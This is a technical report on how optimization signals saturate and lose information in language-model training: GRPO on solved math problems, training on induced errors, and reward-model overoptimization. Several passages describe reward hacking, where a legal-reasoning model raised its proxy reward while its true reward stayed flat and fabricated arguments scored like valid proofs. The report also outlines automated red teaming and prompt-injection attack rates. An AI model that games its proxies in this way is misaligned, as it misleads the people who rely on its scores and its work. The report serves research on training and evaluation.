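# Keeping optimization signals informative once success criteria saturate

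## What does it mean for a success signal to saturate?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve by trial and selection. A system makes several attempts at a task, a check scores each one, and the process favors those that scored well. The *success signal* is the result used to choose between attempts or between whole systems. It may be a pass or fail, a numerical score, or a place in a ranking.

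A success signal *saturates* when nearly all attempts or systems get the same top result, so the signal gives no reason to choose one over another. In exams, statisticians call this a ceiling effect. If half the class scores 100% on an exam, teachers can still use it to check that pupils reached the standard, but not to rank the top half. Whether an exam saturates also depends on who takes it, since the same questions might separate younger pupils very well.

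### Training, attacking and ranking

When a language model is trained to solve mathematics problems, researchers call it the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from that distribution, which here is one attempt at a problem. The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that a rollout on a given problem succeeds. A *verifiable reward* is a reward that comes from a mechanical check. For example, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training makes the responses that earned more reward more likely and the others less likely.

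Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, measured how many problems one small reasoning model already solved nearly every time. They sampled 128 rollouts on each of the roughly 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The model got all 128 right on 2,455 problems and between 121 and 127 right on another 2,147. On about three fifths of the collection, a handful of new attempts would most likely all pass.

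Many tasks, such as writing a summary or a condolence letter, have no answer key. For these, developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how good people would find a response, and use its score instead of the mechanical check.

Selection also drives automated *red teaming*, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that sends a prompt to a target model, observes the response and tries again. The attacking model drops failed attacks and pursues working ones further, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) ran a smaller loop of the same kind. An attacker model writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a defender model answers each attack, and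 a judge model marks each attack as a success or a failure. That mark is the attacker's entire reward. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks, or of requests, for which the judge marks a success. This signal saturates when it nears 100%.

A leaderboard selects among finished systems by ranking their scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top systems now have almost identical scores on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and that most new models come near the ceiling on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. Such a benchmark has lost its *discriminative power*, the ability to separate systems by more than its own noise.

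A tie at the top has different consequences in each setting because the signal is used differently. In mathematics training, it updates a model. A procedure such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each rollout against others on the same prompt) turns differences in reward into changes to the policy, so a tie produces almost no change and wastes computing time. In red teaming, the signal guides a search. A tie there is less obviously a failure, since somebody who wanted one working attack now has it, but it doesn't help somebody who wanted the most serious attack or many different ones. Tava's attacker is itself a policy in training, so it also loses its updates. A leaderboard informs people, and it still ranks the entries when the scores bunch up, so readers can go on choosing products or writing policy based on gaps no bigger than chance would produce.

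### How quickly a pass-or-fail signal fades

For a pass-or-fail result the fading has an exact formula. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The average result is then p. With probability p a result lies 1 − p above that average, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Two independent attempts get different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. The table gives both quantities. Its last column gives the chance that 16 attempts at one task include at least one pass and one fail. Kim and colleagues used this group size in training, as did Tava.

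| Pass rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Two attempts differ | 16 attempts include both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 18% | 81% |
| 0.99 | about 0.01 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.999 | about 0.001 | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Raising the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9 removes a little under two thirds of the variance in results. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 looks minor on a progress chart but removes about nine tenths of what was left. Variance is one of several measures of how much a learner can gain from a group of results, but the choice of measure matters little. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists others, including the entropy of the result and the number of pass-fail pairs in a group, and all of them peak when half the attempts pass. The paper also cautions that a pass rate of one half is useful during training but is not the goal for the finished model.

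The formula is symmetrical, so the signal also vanishes when every attempt fails. A pass rate of 0.01 gives the same variance as one of 0.99. The variance reaches zero only at p = 0 and p = 1, as Bae, Hong and colleagues point out in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a run that started with an attacker that rarely succeeded. The signal grew stronger as the attacker improved, because its success rate was moving toward 50%. The median success rate in training rose from 4.2% over the first three updates to 40.1% over the last three, while the share of attack groups with both successes and failures rose from 39% to 89%.

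When an attacker and a defender are scored on the same attacks, the success signal can saturate for both at once, because an attacker success rate near zero means a defender success rate near 100%. OpenAI reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants to hijack a model) works on the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks give the attacker almost no successes to learn from and the defender almost no failures.

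From here on, this report focuses on the ceiling, where nearly every attempt has met the criterion. At that point we have to ask whether it was the right criterion, a question that doesn't arise at the floor, where no attempt has met it yet.

Using a finer scale does not prevent saturation either. *SCOPE* (2026) uses the fact that any score between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), which is never above 1/4. This holds because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the average square is at most m, and the variance, which is the average square minus m², is at most m(1 − m). Pass-or-fail results reach this bound, so partial-credit scores that average 0.99 can vary no more than the results of a test with a 99% pass rate. Graded scores can help when they lower an average that was close to 1, but they help much less when nearly all scores are still close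 to full marks.

### Why the top goes flat

Behind every success signal stands something that its designers want and usually cannot measure directly. That is the *target*. The *proxy* is the measure that the process optimizes in its place. In mathematics training the target might be sound reasoning and the proxy a matching final answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say that a reward is misspecified whenever the proxy fails to rank outputs in the same order as the target would. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. (In that saying "target" just means the thing people aim at, which is what this vocabulary calls the proxy.)

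A saturated success signal can mean that the system has mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation of a valid benchmark may simply mean that models can now do what it tests. But perfect scores are weaker evidence of mastery than they seem. A model that fails a problem 2% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one set of 128 attempts in thirteen. The model probably still fails occasionally on some of the 2,455 "perfect" problems in the MATH experiment, and Kim and colleagues note more generally that rare wrong solutions persist on problems with near-perfect accuracy.

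A signal can also saturate because the measure is too coarse. A twenty-meter ruler gives the same reading for every tree taller than twenty meters. Similarly, a check on the final answer gives a score of 1 to both a clean derivation and a muddled one that happens to reach the right answer. On benchmarks, the usual problem is too few questions, so chance moves the scores by more than the real gap between the best systems. Akhtar and colleagues found that top scores were less bunched on larger test sets. A single overall score can also hide differences between subskills.

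The remaining possibility is that the measure is being gamed, so that attempts get the top result without having the quality it is meant to measure. Gaming often starts when a measure is too coarse to separate good attempts from bad ones. Wang and colleagues observe that a flawed proxy may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. This is a minor problem until a training process optimizes that score, which can push the model toward fabricated arguments if they are easier to produce. Gaming doesn't require intent, and something similar can happen by accident on leaderboards when test questions or close variants of them end up in a model's training data.

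These explanations call for different responses. If the task has been mastered, it makes sense to move on to something else. If the measure is too coarse, it needs more resolution. If it is being gamed, it needs repair, because more resolution would only leave more room for gaming. All three explanations produce the same top scores, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the saturated measure. In OpenAI's report, for example, several prompt-injection benchmarks are saturated, with the newest model above 97%. But a model can look safer by refusing more requests or becoming less capable, so OpenAI also tested general capabilities and the tendency to refuse legitimate requests. It found normal capabilities unaffected and concluded that the model had become better at resisting malicious instructions.

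### Variation, information and validity

A working success signal needs three separate properties. Its scores have to vary. The variation has to carry *information*, meaning that it reflects real differences between the attempts. It also has to be *valid*, meaning that those differences concern the target. Spreading out the scores of a saturated signal is therefore not enough to fix it. For example, adding a random number to every perfect score would create variation, but it would be useless because it wouldn't reflect any difference between the attempts.

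In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing variation without information. They trained two small language models only on problems that the models already solved eight times out of eight, which give ordinary GRPO almost nothing to learn from. In one variant, they added imaginary failures to each group's average. Every real attempt then scored above average by the same amount, so nothing distinguished one correct solution from another. The larger model's mean score over eight benchmarks was 38.74 after ordinary GRPO and between 32.36 and 36.60 with the imaginary failures, depending on how many the researchers added. The smaller model's mean score, however, rose with the imaginary failures, from 28.93 to 30.70 at best.

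In a cleaner comparison from the same work, the researchers added wrong solutions to the all-correct groups in two ways. When they replaced the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one, both models did worse than under ordinary GRPO (27.70 and 33.38). When they had the model write a wrong solution from scratch, both did better than under ordinary GRPO (31.53 and 41.22). Both methods bring back variation in the reward, but they differed in whether the failures looked like real failures.

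*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines when small models' benchmark scores predict which of two large models will score higher. It measures the spread of scores across models and the noise, meaning how much a single model's score varies between checkpoints near the end of training. Scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, were steady but very close together, while ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a wide spread and a lot of noise. The ratio of spread to noise predicted how reliably small-model scores identified the better large model, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither measure did so alone. A wide spread of scores is therefore weak evidence without a measurement of the noise.

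Validity and variation can each occur without the other. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. They treat its variance separately, as a measure of how far apart it scores the responses that the policy is likely to produce. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the likely responses nearly the same score. They prove that training can then be arbitrarily slow, even slower than with a reward model that ranks most pairs incorrectly but scores them far apart. The proof assumes a simplified policy and exact gradients, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support this result. They also show that the same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all.

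The opposite failure is harder to notice because the training curve looks healthy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied a legal reasoning model using a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Nothing in that run had saturated. The paper reports that every one of those features shifted in the rewarded direction, so the signal varied and the model picked up on real differences between its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

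## Why do solved problems stop teaching a model, and can they be made useful again?

The legal reasoning proxy kept varying but measured the wrong thing. Mathematics training usually has the opposite problem once rewards reach their maximum. A matching final answer is a decent proxy for a correct solution, but when every sampled answer to a problem is correct, the rewards are equal and GRPO gets almost no training signal.

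### From rewards to updates

For each problem, the policy samples G rollouts, typically 8 or 16, and rollout i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes the mean μ of the group's rewards and their standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance). The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the advantage of the rollout it belongs to. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move any token's probability, and many versions also add a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

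Older methods trained a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which avoids the extra computation of a critic. The drawback is that a rollout can be scored only relative to the other rollouts in its group.

Suppose six of eight rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If seven pass, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight fail.

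Some algebra shows what a mixed group teaches. Let p̂ be the share of the group that passed. Let g₊ be the average change to the model's parameters that would make the correct rollouts more likely, and g₋ the same for the wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping, ε and corrections for length, the group's update is

√(p̂(1 − p̂)) × (g₊ − g₋).

The first factor, the standard deviation, sets the size of the update. Kim and colleagues use this scaling to explain why a model learns so little from nearly solved problems. The second factor, the difference between the correct attempts and the wrong ones, sets the content of the update. If a group has no wrong attempts, there is no g₋ to subtract.

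### How often every attempt agrees

A problem with pass rate p produces a uniform group with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

a formula that Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use to describe where GRPO stalls. For groups of eight, this is about 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. Sampling more rollouts helps only slowly. At p = 0.99, it takes 69 of them to have an even chance of seeing a single failure.

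Uniform groups are common in practice. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained six models on 500 problems of intermediate difficulty and found that 28% to 45% of groups were uniform, depending on the model. For one 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, 15% of groups were all correct and 25% all wrong. Across 245 combinations of model size, difficulty and group size, the share of uniform groups in the first 100 training steps had a correlation of −0.79 with final accuracy. The correlation alone doesn't prove that uniform groups cause poor results, since a model trained on unsuitable problems would probably have both.

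Agrawal and colleagues call groups in which every attempt is correct "mostly harmless". Their method adds a second source of feedback only when every attempt fails, because they consider fully correct groups already solved. This is hard to dispute for any single problem, but the rollouts take as much compute to generate as useful ones, which is why some training systems discard uniform groups and sample others. When the advantages are zero, the KL term is also the only thing still acting on the policy, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

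Developers train models on competition problems because they hope the practice will improve performance on other problems, not because they need those particular answers. A model could therefore still have something to learn from a problem it has already solved, if there were a way to extract it.

### Training only on solved problems

Yang and colleagues tested this by training only on problems that the model had already solved eight times out of eight. They used about 4,300 MATH problems and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each run made two passes through the problems in groups of eight. The researchers then intervened at four points in the procedure: the problems, the rollouts, the rewards and the advantages.

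The most successful intervention was to have the policy write wrong solutions on purpose. An added instruction asked it to solve the problem as a student with one subtle, plausible misconception. It had to choose the misconception privately, follow it consistently through a coherent solution, and end with a wrong answer. Each group of eight included two such solutions, so GRPO could compare them with correct ones.

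The table gives the average score over eight benchmarks. Four test mathematics (MATH-500, Minerva, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition), two test science and general reasoning (GPQA and BBH), and two test whether a model follows instructions (IFBench and IFEval).

| What the researchers changed | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model, no training) | 28.15 | 35.76 |
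| Ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Problems: irrelevant information added | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Problems: rephrased | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Rollouts: more random sampling | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Rollouts: self-generated wrong solutions | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Rewards: reward model's score added | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Rewards: judge's score for reasoning added | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Rewards: judge's score for diversity added | 27.97 | 35.11 |
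| Advantages: two artificial zeros per group | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Advantages: three artificial zeros per group | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Apart from the wrong solutions, only the reward model's score improved on ordinary GRPO for both models. Training the models to copy a larger model's correct solutions produced averages of 27.51 and 35.62, slightly below those of the untrained base models. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) reports similarly uneven results from using finer quality signals on perfectly solved questions, with large gains on simple arithmetic but modest or even negative results on grade-school word problems.

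Ordinary GRPO did better than the theory of vanished advantages might suggest, raising the 4B model's score on AIME 2025 from 13.13 to 27.40 using only problems that the model had already solved eight times in a row. This is probably because the model still failed some of these problems occasionally. A problem with a pass rate of 0.98 has an 85% chance of getting through that filter, and about 15% of its training groups will then include a failure and produce a real update. So the experiment compares a weak signal with a stronger one.

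The gain from wrong solutions looks reliable for the 1.7B model. Over three training runs of each method, the model averaged 29.38 with GRPO and 32.04 with wrong solutions, and runs of the same method differed by much less than that gap. Scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks in the main comparison. The 4B result is harder to interpret. The wrong mathematics solutions did no better than ordinary GRPO on the four mathematics benchmarks overall, with two small gains, no change on MATH-500 and a loss of 1.9 points on AIME 2025. All of the improvement in the average came from the other four benchmarks, nearly half of it from GPQA alone. Ordinary GRPO had lowered the GPQA score from 38.89 to 31.31, while the runs with wrong solutions reached 40.40. Much of the benefit for this model therefore came from avoiding the damage done by ordinary GRPO.

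Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, improved its average score from 24.97 to 25.63 but got worse on five of the eight benchmarks. I would not rely much on that gain, and nobody has yet shown the effect in a large model.

In practice, training sets mix solved and unsolved problems, so Yang and colleagues also varied the share of saturated problems and added wrong solutions only to the saturated ones. The average was 1.8 to 3.1 points higher than with GRPO at every mixture, including one in which only 40% of the problems were saturated. They also ran a preliminary version that checked for newly solved problems every ten steps. By step 80 it had found another 443, which shows how quickly problems in a training set can become saturated.

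### A larger signal with nothing in it

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why the wrong solutions worked, while the imaginary failures and the swapped final answers did worse than ordinary GRPO on the 4B model.

The imaginary failures pad the group's rewards with k artificial zeros. The zeros have no text attached, so there is no failed response to make less likely. Their effect is to give every real rollout an advantage of roughly √(k/G). With eight rollouts, that is 0.5 for two zeros and 1 for eight. The 4B model's average did not rise steadily with the size of the advantage. It was 36.60 with one zero, 32.90 with two, 35.87 with three and 32.36 with eight. With eight zeros, its score on AIME 2025 fell to 3.65, from 13.13 before any training.

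The update formula suggests why. Padding keeps g₊ but adds no g₋. On a problem that the policy always solves, g₊ is zero on average, because the probabilities of its responses must sum to one and so cannot all increase at once. Each update therefore only favors the eight solutions that happened to be sampled over equally good ones that weren't, and adding more zeros amplifies this random effect.

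If the policy still fails occasionally, g₊ points weakly toward success, so padding can carry some signal. This may be why He and colleagues got a better result from a similar method. They added artificial rewards to uniform groups while training on their intermediate problems, where an all-correct group often comes from a problem the policy still fails often. Treating only the all-correct groups raised one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 60.8%, with a spread of about 1.5 points between runs. Treating only the all-wrong groups raised it to 63.2%, and treating both raised it to 67.2%. The two methods also differ in that He and colleagues used artificial rewards between 0 and 1, while Yang and colleagues used zeros. The same explanation would fit the 1.7B model's gain from padding if that model still failed more often on its solved problems, but the researchers did not measure this.

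Other fixes to the advantage have the same limit. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) mixes the group's statistics with past results on similar problems. An all-correct group can then score above the historical average, which gives information about the problem, but all its rollouts still get the same advantage.

A correct solution with a swapped answer provides text to train on, but GRPO applies the rollout's low advantage to every token. With two altered solutions in a group of eight, each token of their correct reasoning gets an advantage of −1.73, while the same kind of reasoning in the other six gets +0.58. Over the reasoning tokens, g₊ and g₋ cancel on average and leave noise. Only the answers differ systematically, and that difference teaches the model not to write a wrong number after a correct derivation, which it hardly needed to learn. The 4B model's MATH-500 score fell from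 70.60 under GRPO to 54.20 with the altered solutions, and its AIME 2025 score fell to 3.96.

Yang and colleagues also gave the model the opening of a solution and had it continue toward a wrong answer chosen in advance. The averages, 30.29 and 37.31, were better than with a swapped answer but worse than with a wrong solution written from scratch. Across the three methods, training went better when more of the text matched its low reward.

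These comparisons separate the size of a signal from its information more cleanly than most experiments in this area. The size of the advantage doesn't predict whether the update will help, which depends on what distinguishes high-reward rollouts from low-reward ones.

### Starting from a real mistake

That study used wrong solutions produced on request, but Kim and colleagues use errors that the model made by itself. Their method, *failure-prefix conditioning*, starts from the 2,147 MATH problems that their model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, solved almost, but not quite, every time. They set the cutoff at a pass rate of 15/16 because training used groups of sixteen, and above that rate a group contains less than one failure on average.

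For each problem, they took one failed attempt and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They had the model continue from each cut and measured how often it reached the right answer. A longer wrong opening usually makes recovery harder, so the pass rate tends to fall past 0.5 as the opening gets longer. They kept the opening whose pass rate was closest to 0.5, attached it to the problem, and trained on the result with a close variant of GRPO. The wrong opening counts as part of the prompt, so training changes only what the model writes after it.

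Training on old problems with a bad start raised mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems reached 40.7%, and training on the whole MATH collection reached 40.9%. Training on 2,147 new problems of ideal difficulty, which the model solved about half the time, reached 44.0%, so by this measure the old problems with a bad start were about as useful as the new ones.

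The exact target pass rate mattered little. Targets of 0.25 and 0.75 gave 44.2% and 43.9%, and cutting every failed attempt in half gave 44.3%. That shortcut saves much of the work but still requires searching for failures, which took 960,000 attempts in all. The method can't help with problems that produced no failures.

The researchers gave each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions to each of 131 test questions. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the base model and 16.9 for the model trained on fresh problems, but only 6.5 for the model trained on failed openings. So training on failed openings taught the model to recover from a bad start, an ability that better general performance alone doesn't produce. However, when given the first 30% of a correct solution, this model improved only from 53.4% to 65.5%, while the base model improved from 50.3% to 70.3%. Practice on misleading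 openings seems to make a model less inclined to build on good ones too.

Failed openings also become less useful as training continues. Further training on the same set did not improve on the peak of 44.5%, but collecting new failures from the improved model raised it to 45.0%. Adding the unsolved MATH problems to the training set lowered the result to 42.3%. The researchers suggest that many of those problems soon became saturated and diluted the rest, but they did not test this. All of these results come from one small model and one subject.

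### Taking the less likely path

Changing how the model samples is a way to find failures with less compute. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Mixed-CUTS. Language models normally choose each token in proportion to its probability, so they almost always choose a token with a very high probability. After the first five tokens, Mixed-CUTS takes the five most likely candidates, drops any with a probability below 3%, and picks among the rest with equal chances. A token with a probability of 5% can then come up as often as one with 90%. Mixed-CUTS generates half of each group of sixteen responses this way and the other half with ordinary sampling.

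Let the two halves have mean rewards μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². The variance of the whole group is

½(σ₁² + σ₂²) + ¼(μ₁ − μ₂)².

If the ordinary half always succeeds and the exploratory half succeeds 90% of the time, the total variance is 0.0475, the same as for a single group with a pass rate of 0.95. The method works on a solved problem only when the exploratory sampling leads to some mistakes. With sixteen correct answers, both terms in Liang and colleagues' formula are zero, and so is every advantage. This contradicts their claim that the contrast between the two kinds of solution restores a signal even when all of them are correct.

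When the same two Qwen3 models were trained on the full MATH collection, Mixed-CUTS scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2025, with 28.1% against 22.8% for the 1.7B model and 41.7% against 26.6% for the 4B model. On a harder training set, GRPO alone brought the 4B model to 54.1%, and Mixed-CUTS added only 1.9 points. We would expect this smaller gain if Mixed-CUTS helps by producing failures, because hard problems already produce them. The results also depend on the settings. With nine candidate tokens instead of five, the 1.7B model dropped to 21.5%, below GRPO.

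The method has not transferred well. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their solved problems, the 1.7B model's average rose to 30.91, but the 4B model's fell to 36.79, and the 4B model scored 10.73 on AIME 2025, compared with 27.40 under GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 17.35, below its untrained score of 22.98. The two experiments used different token limits as well as different training problems. Liang and colleagues let the 4B model write up to 12,000 tokens and saw its solutions grow longer during training, while the later study stopped at 4,096, which could have cut off that growth. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge a theoretical weakness in the method, which is that GRPO treats the exploratory rollouts as ordinary samples from the policy even though they are not.

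### Would the model really make these errors?

A model asked to write a wrong solution may make different mistakes from the ones it makes by accident. Training it to avoid the deliberate mistakes might not reduce the accidental ones.

There is some evidence that deliberately produced mistakes differ from ordinary ones. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce wrong solutions by rewarding it for wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then had another model classify the errors. Mistakes from ordinary sampling were mostly logical, such as a faulty inference or a false premise, while the deliberately produced ones were mostly errors of knowledge, such as a misapplied theorem in an otherwise coherent argument.

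Manufactured errors were better teaching material than natural ones. Di and colleagues used each kind in preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and trains it to favor the better one. They started from three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Pairs with manufactured errors raised the average score of all three, though by less than a point. Pairs with natural errors lowered all three, by about four points in the worst case. The researchers argue that natural errors were often too easy to tell from correct solutions, so the model could learn the difference without reasoning any better.

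An atypical induced error may therefore still be useful if avoiding it requires attention to details that also matter elsewhere. This would fit the gains outside mathematics in the 4B experiment, too. But preference training differs from GRPO, and a gain of less than a point is weak evidence for a general claim about how models learn from mistakes.

The model's starting ability matters too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compares training on only wrong attempts with training on only correct ones. Wrong attempts were enough when the model was already strong in the subject, but correct attempts worked better when it was weak. A model is almost by definition strong on the problems it has saturated, which makes them well suited to learning from errors.

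Some methods are designed to bring induced errors closer to the model's own habits. In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), the model first attempts the problem, then writes an instruction for flawed reasoning based on that attempt. This ties the flaw to how the model approached the problem, though a successful attempt still gives little information about how the next one might fail.

A direct test would be to sort a model's natural mistakes by type, train the model on induced mistakes, and check which types of natural mistake became rarer. Yang and colleagues report benchmark scores, which don't show this. The recovery experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest, because it measures what happens after the model makes a mistake on its own, and the errors in its training set were also ones the model had made.

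## What happens when the reward is a learned score?

The MATH experiments relied on a program that could check every answer. Where no such check exists, the reward comes from a reward model. Training a policy on the score of a reward model that predicts people's preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A learned score has no built-in maximum, so it can still rank responses that would all pass a pass-or-fail check. The risk is that differences in score will stop reflecting meaningful differences between the responses.

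### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

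P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of four points gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would leave them unchanged, so no particular score means "perfect". The comparisons constrain the scores only for the kinds of responses people compared, and the reward model extrapolates to everything else. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, including lengths no one rated. Training the policy makes this worse, because it moves the policy toward whatever scores highest and so away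 from the responses people judged. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a drift into regions with little training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

### The score rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, which researchers had often seen but not carefully quantified. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization.

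They optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a critic. To measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the new policy's responses. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

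- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly that improvement erodes. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gold score has returned to its starting value. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

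Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. With equal variances, that is half a point. Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller but never reverses them. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to get worse as the policy moves away from the training data, and Gao and colleagues think this accounts for most of β.

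Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one didn't improve it. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score that the policy could reach at a given KL divergence. The main weakness of the design is that the gold standard is itself a reward model, so the curves leave out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

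Later studies have found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 took the place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes the pattern as recurring in practice: the training reward keeps climbing and the run looks healthy, but other evaluations peak and then decline.

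How far a policy can safely go depends on how much preference data stands behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

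√min(log M, K).

They proved this for a simplified model, and the predicted dependence on M fit their experiments closely, although log M without the square root fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. When data is the limit, squaring the number of comparisons increases the gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that the optimization budget K should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget misses some of the gain, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The experiments only selected or reweighted sampled responses, so nobody has yet tested the rule on a policy in training.

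A more accurate judge does not reliably prevent the decline. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with judges that compare two stories and give a verdict in words. They rated the policies with Elo scores, computed from head-to-head contests decided by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. One judge, which reasoned before giving its verdict, agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of a fixed set of story pairs, up from 60.0% before training. The policy trained with it peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By the same step, a policy trained with the untrained version of the judge had reached 542. Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed set but produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of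 this difference. A limited check with another gold model was inconclusive.

### Accurate but nearly flat

Razin and colleagues also proved that even an accurate reward model trains the policy slowly if it barely separates the likely responses. Each response contributes to the policy's update in proportion to its probability and its advantage (here, its reward minus the average), so training on nearly equal rewards changes the policy very little.

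The harder part of the proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the small initial gradient does not grow quickly and the policy stays near its starting point for a long time. If v is the average variance of the rewards under the initial policy, the time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to v^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to improvement in the true reward as well as the proxy.

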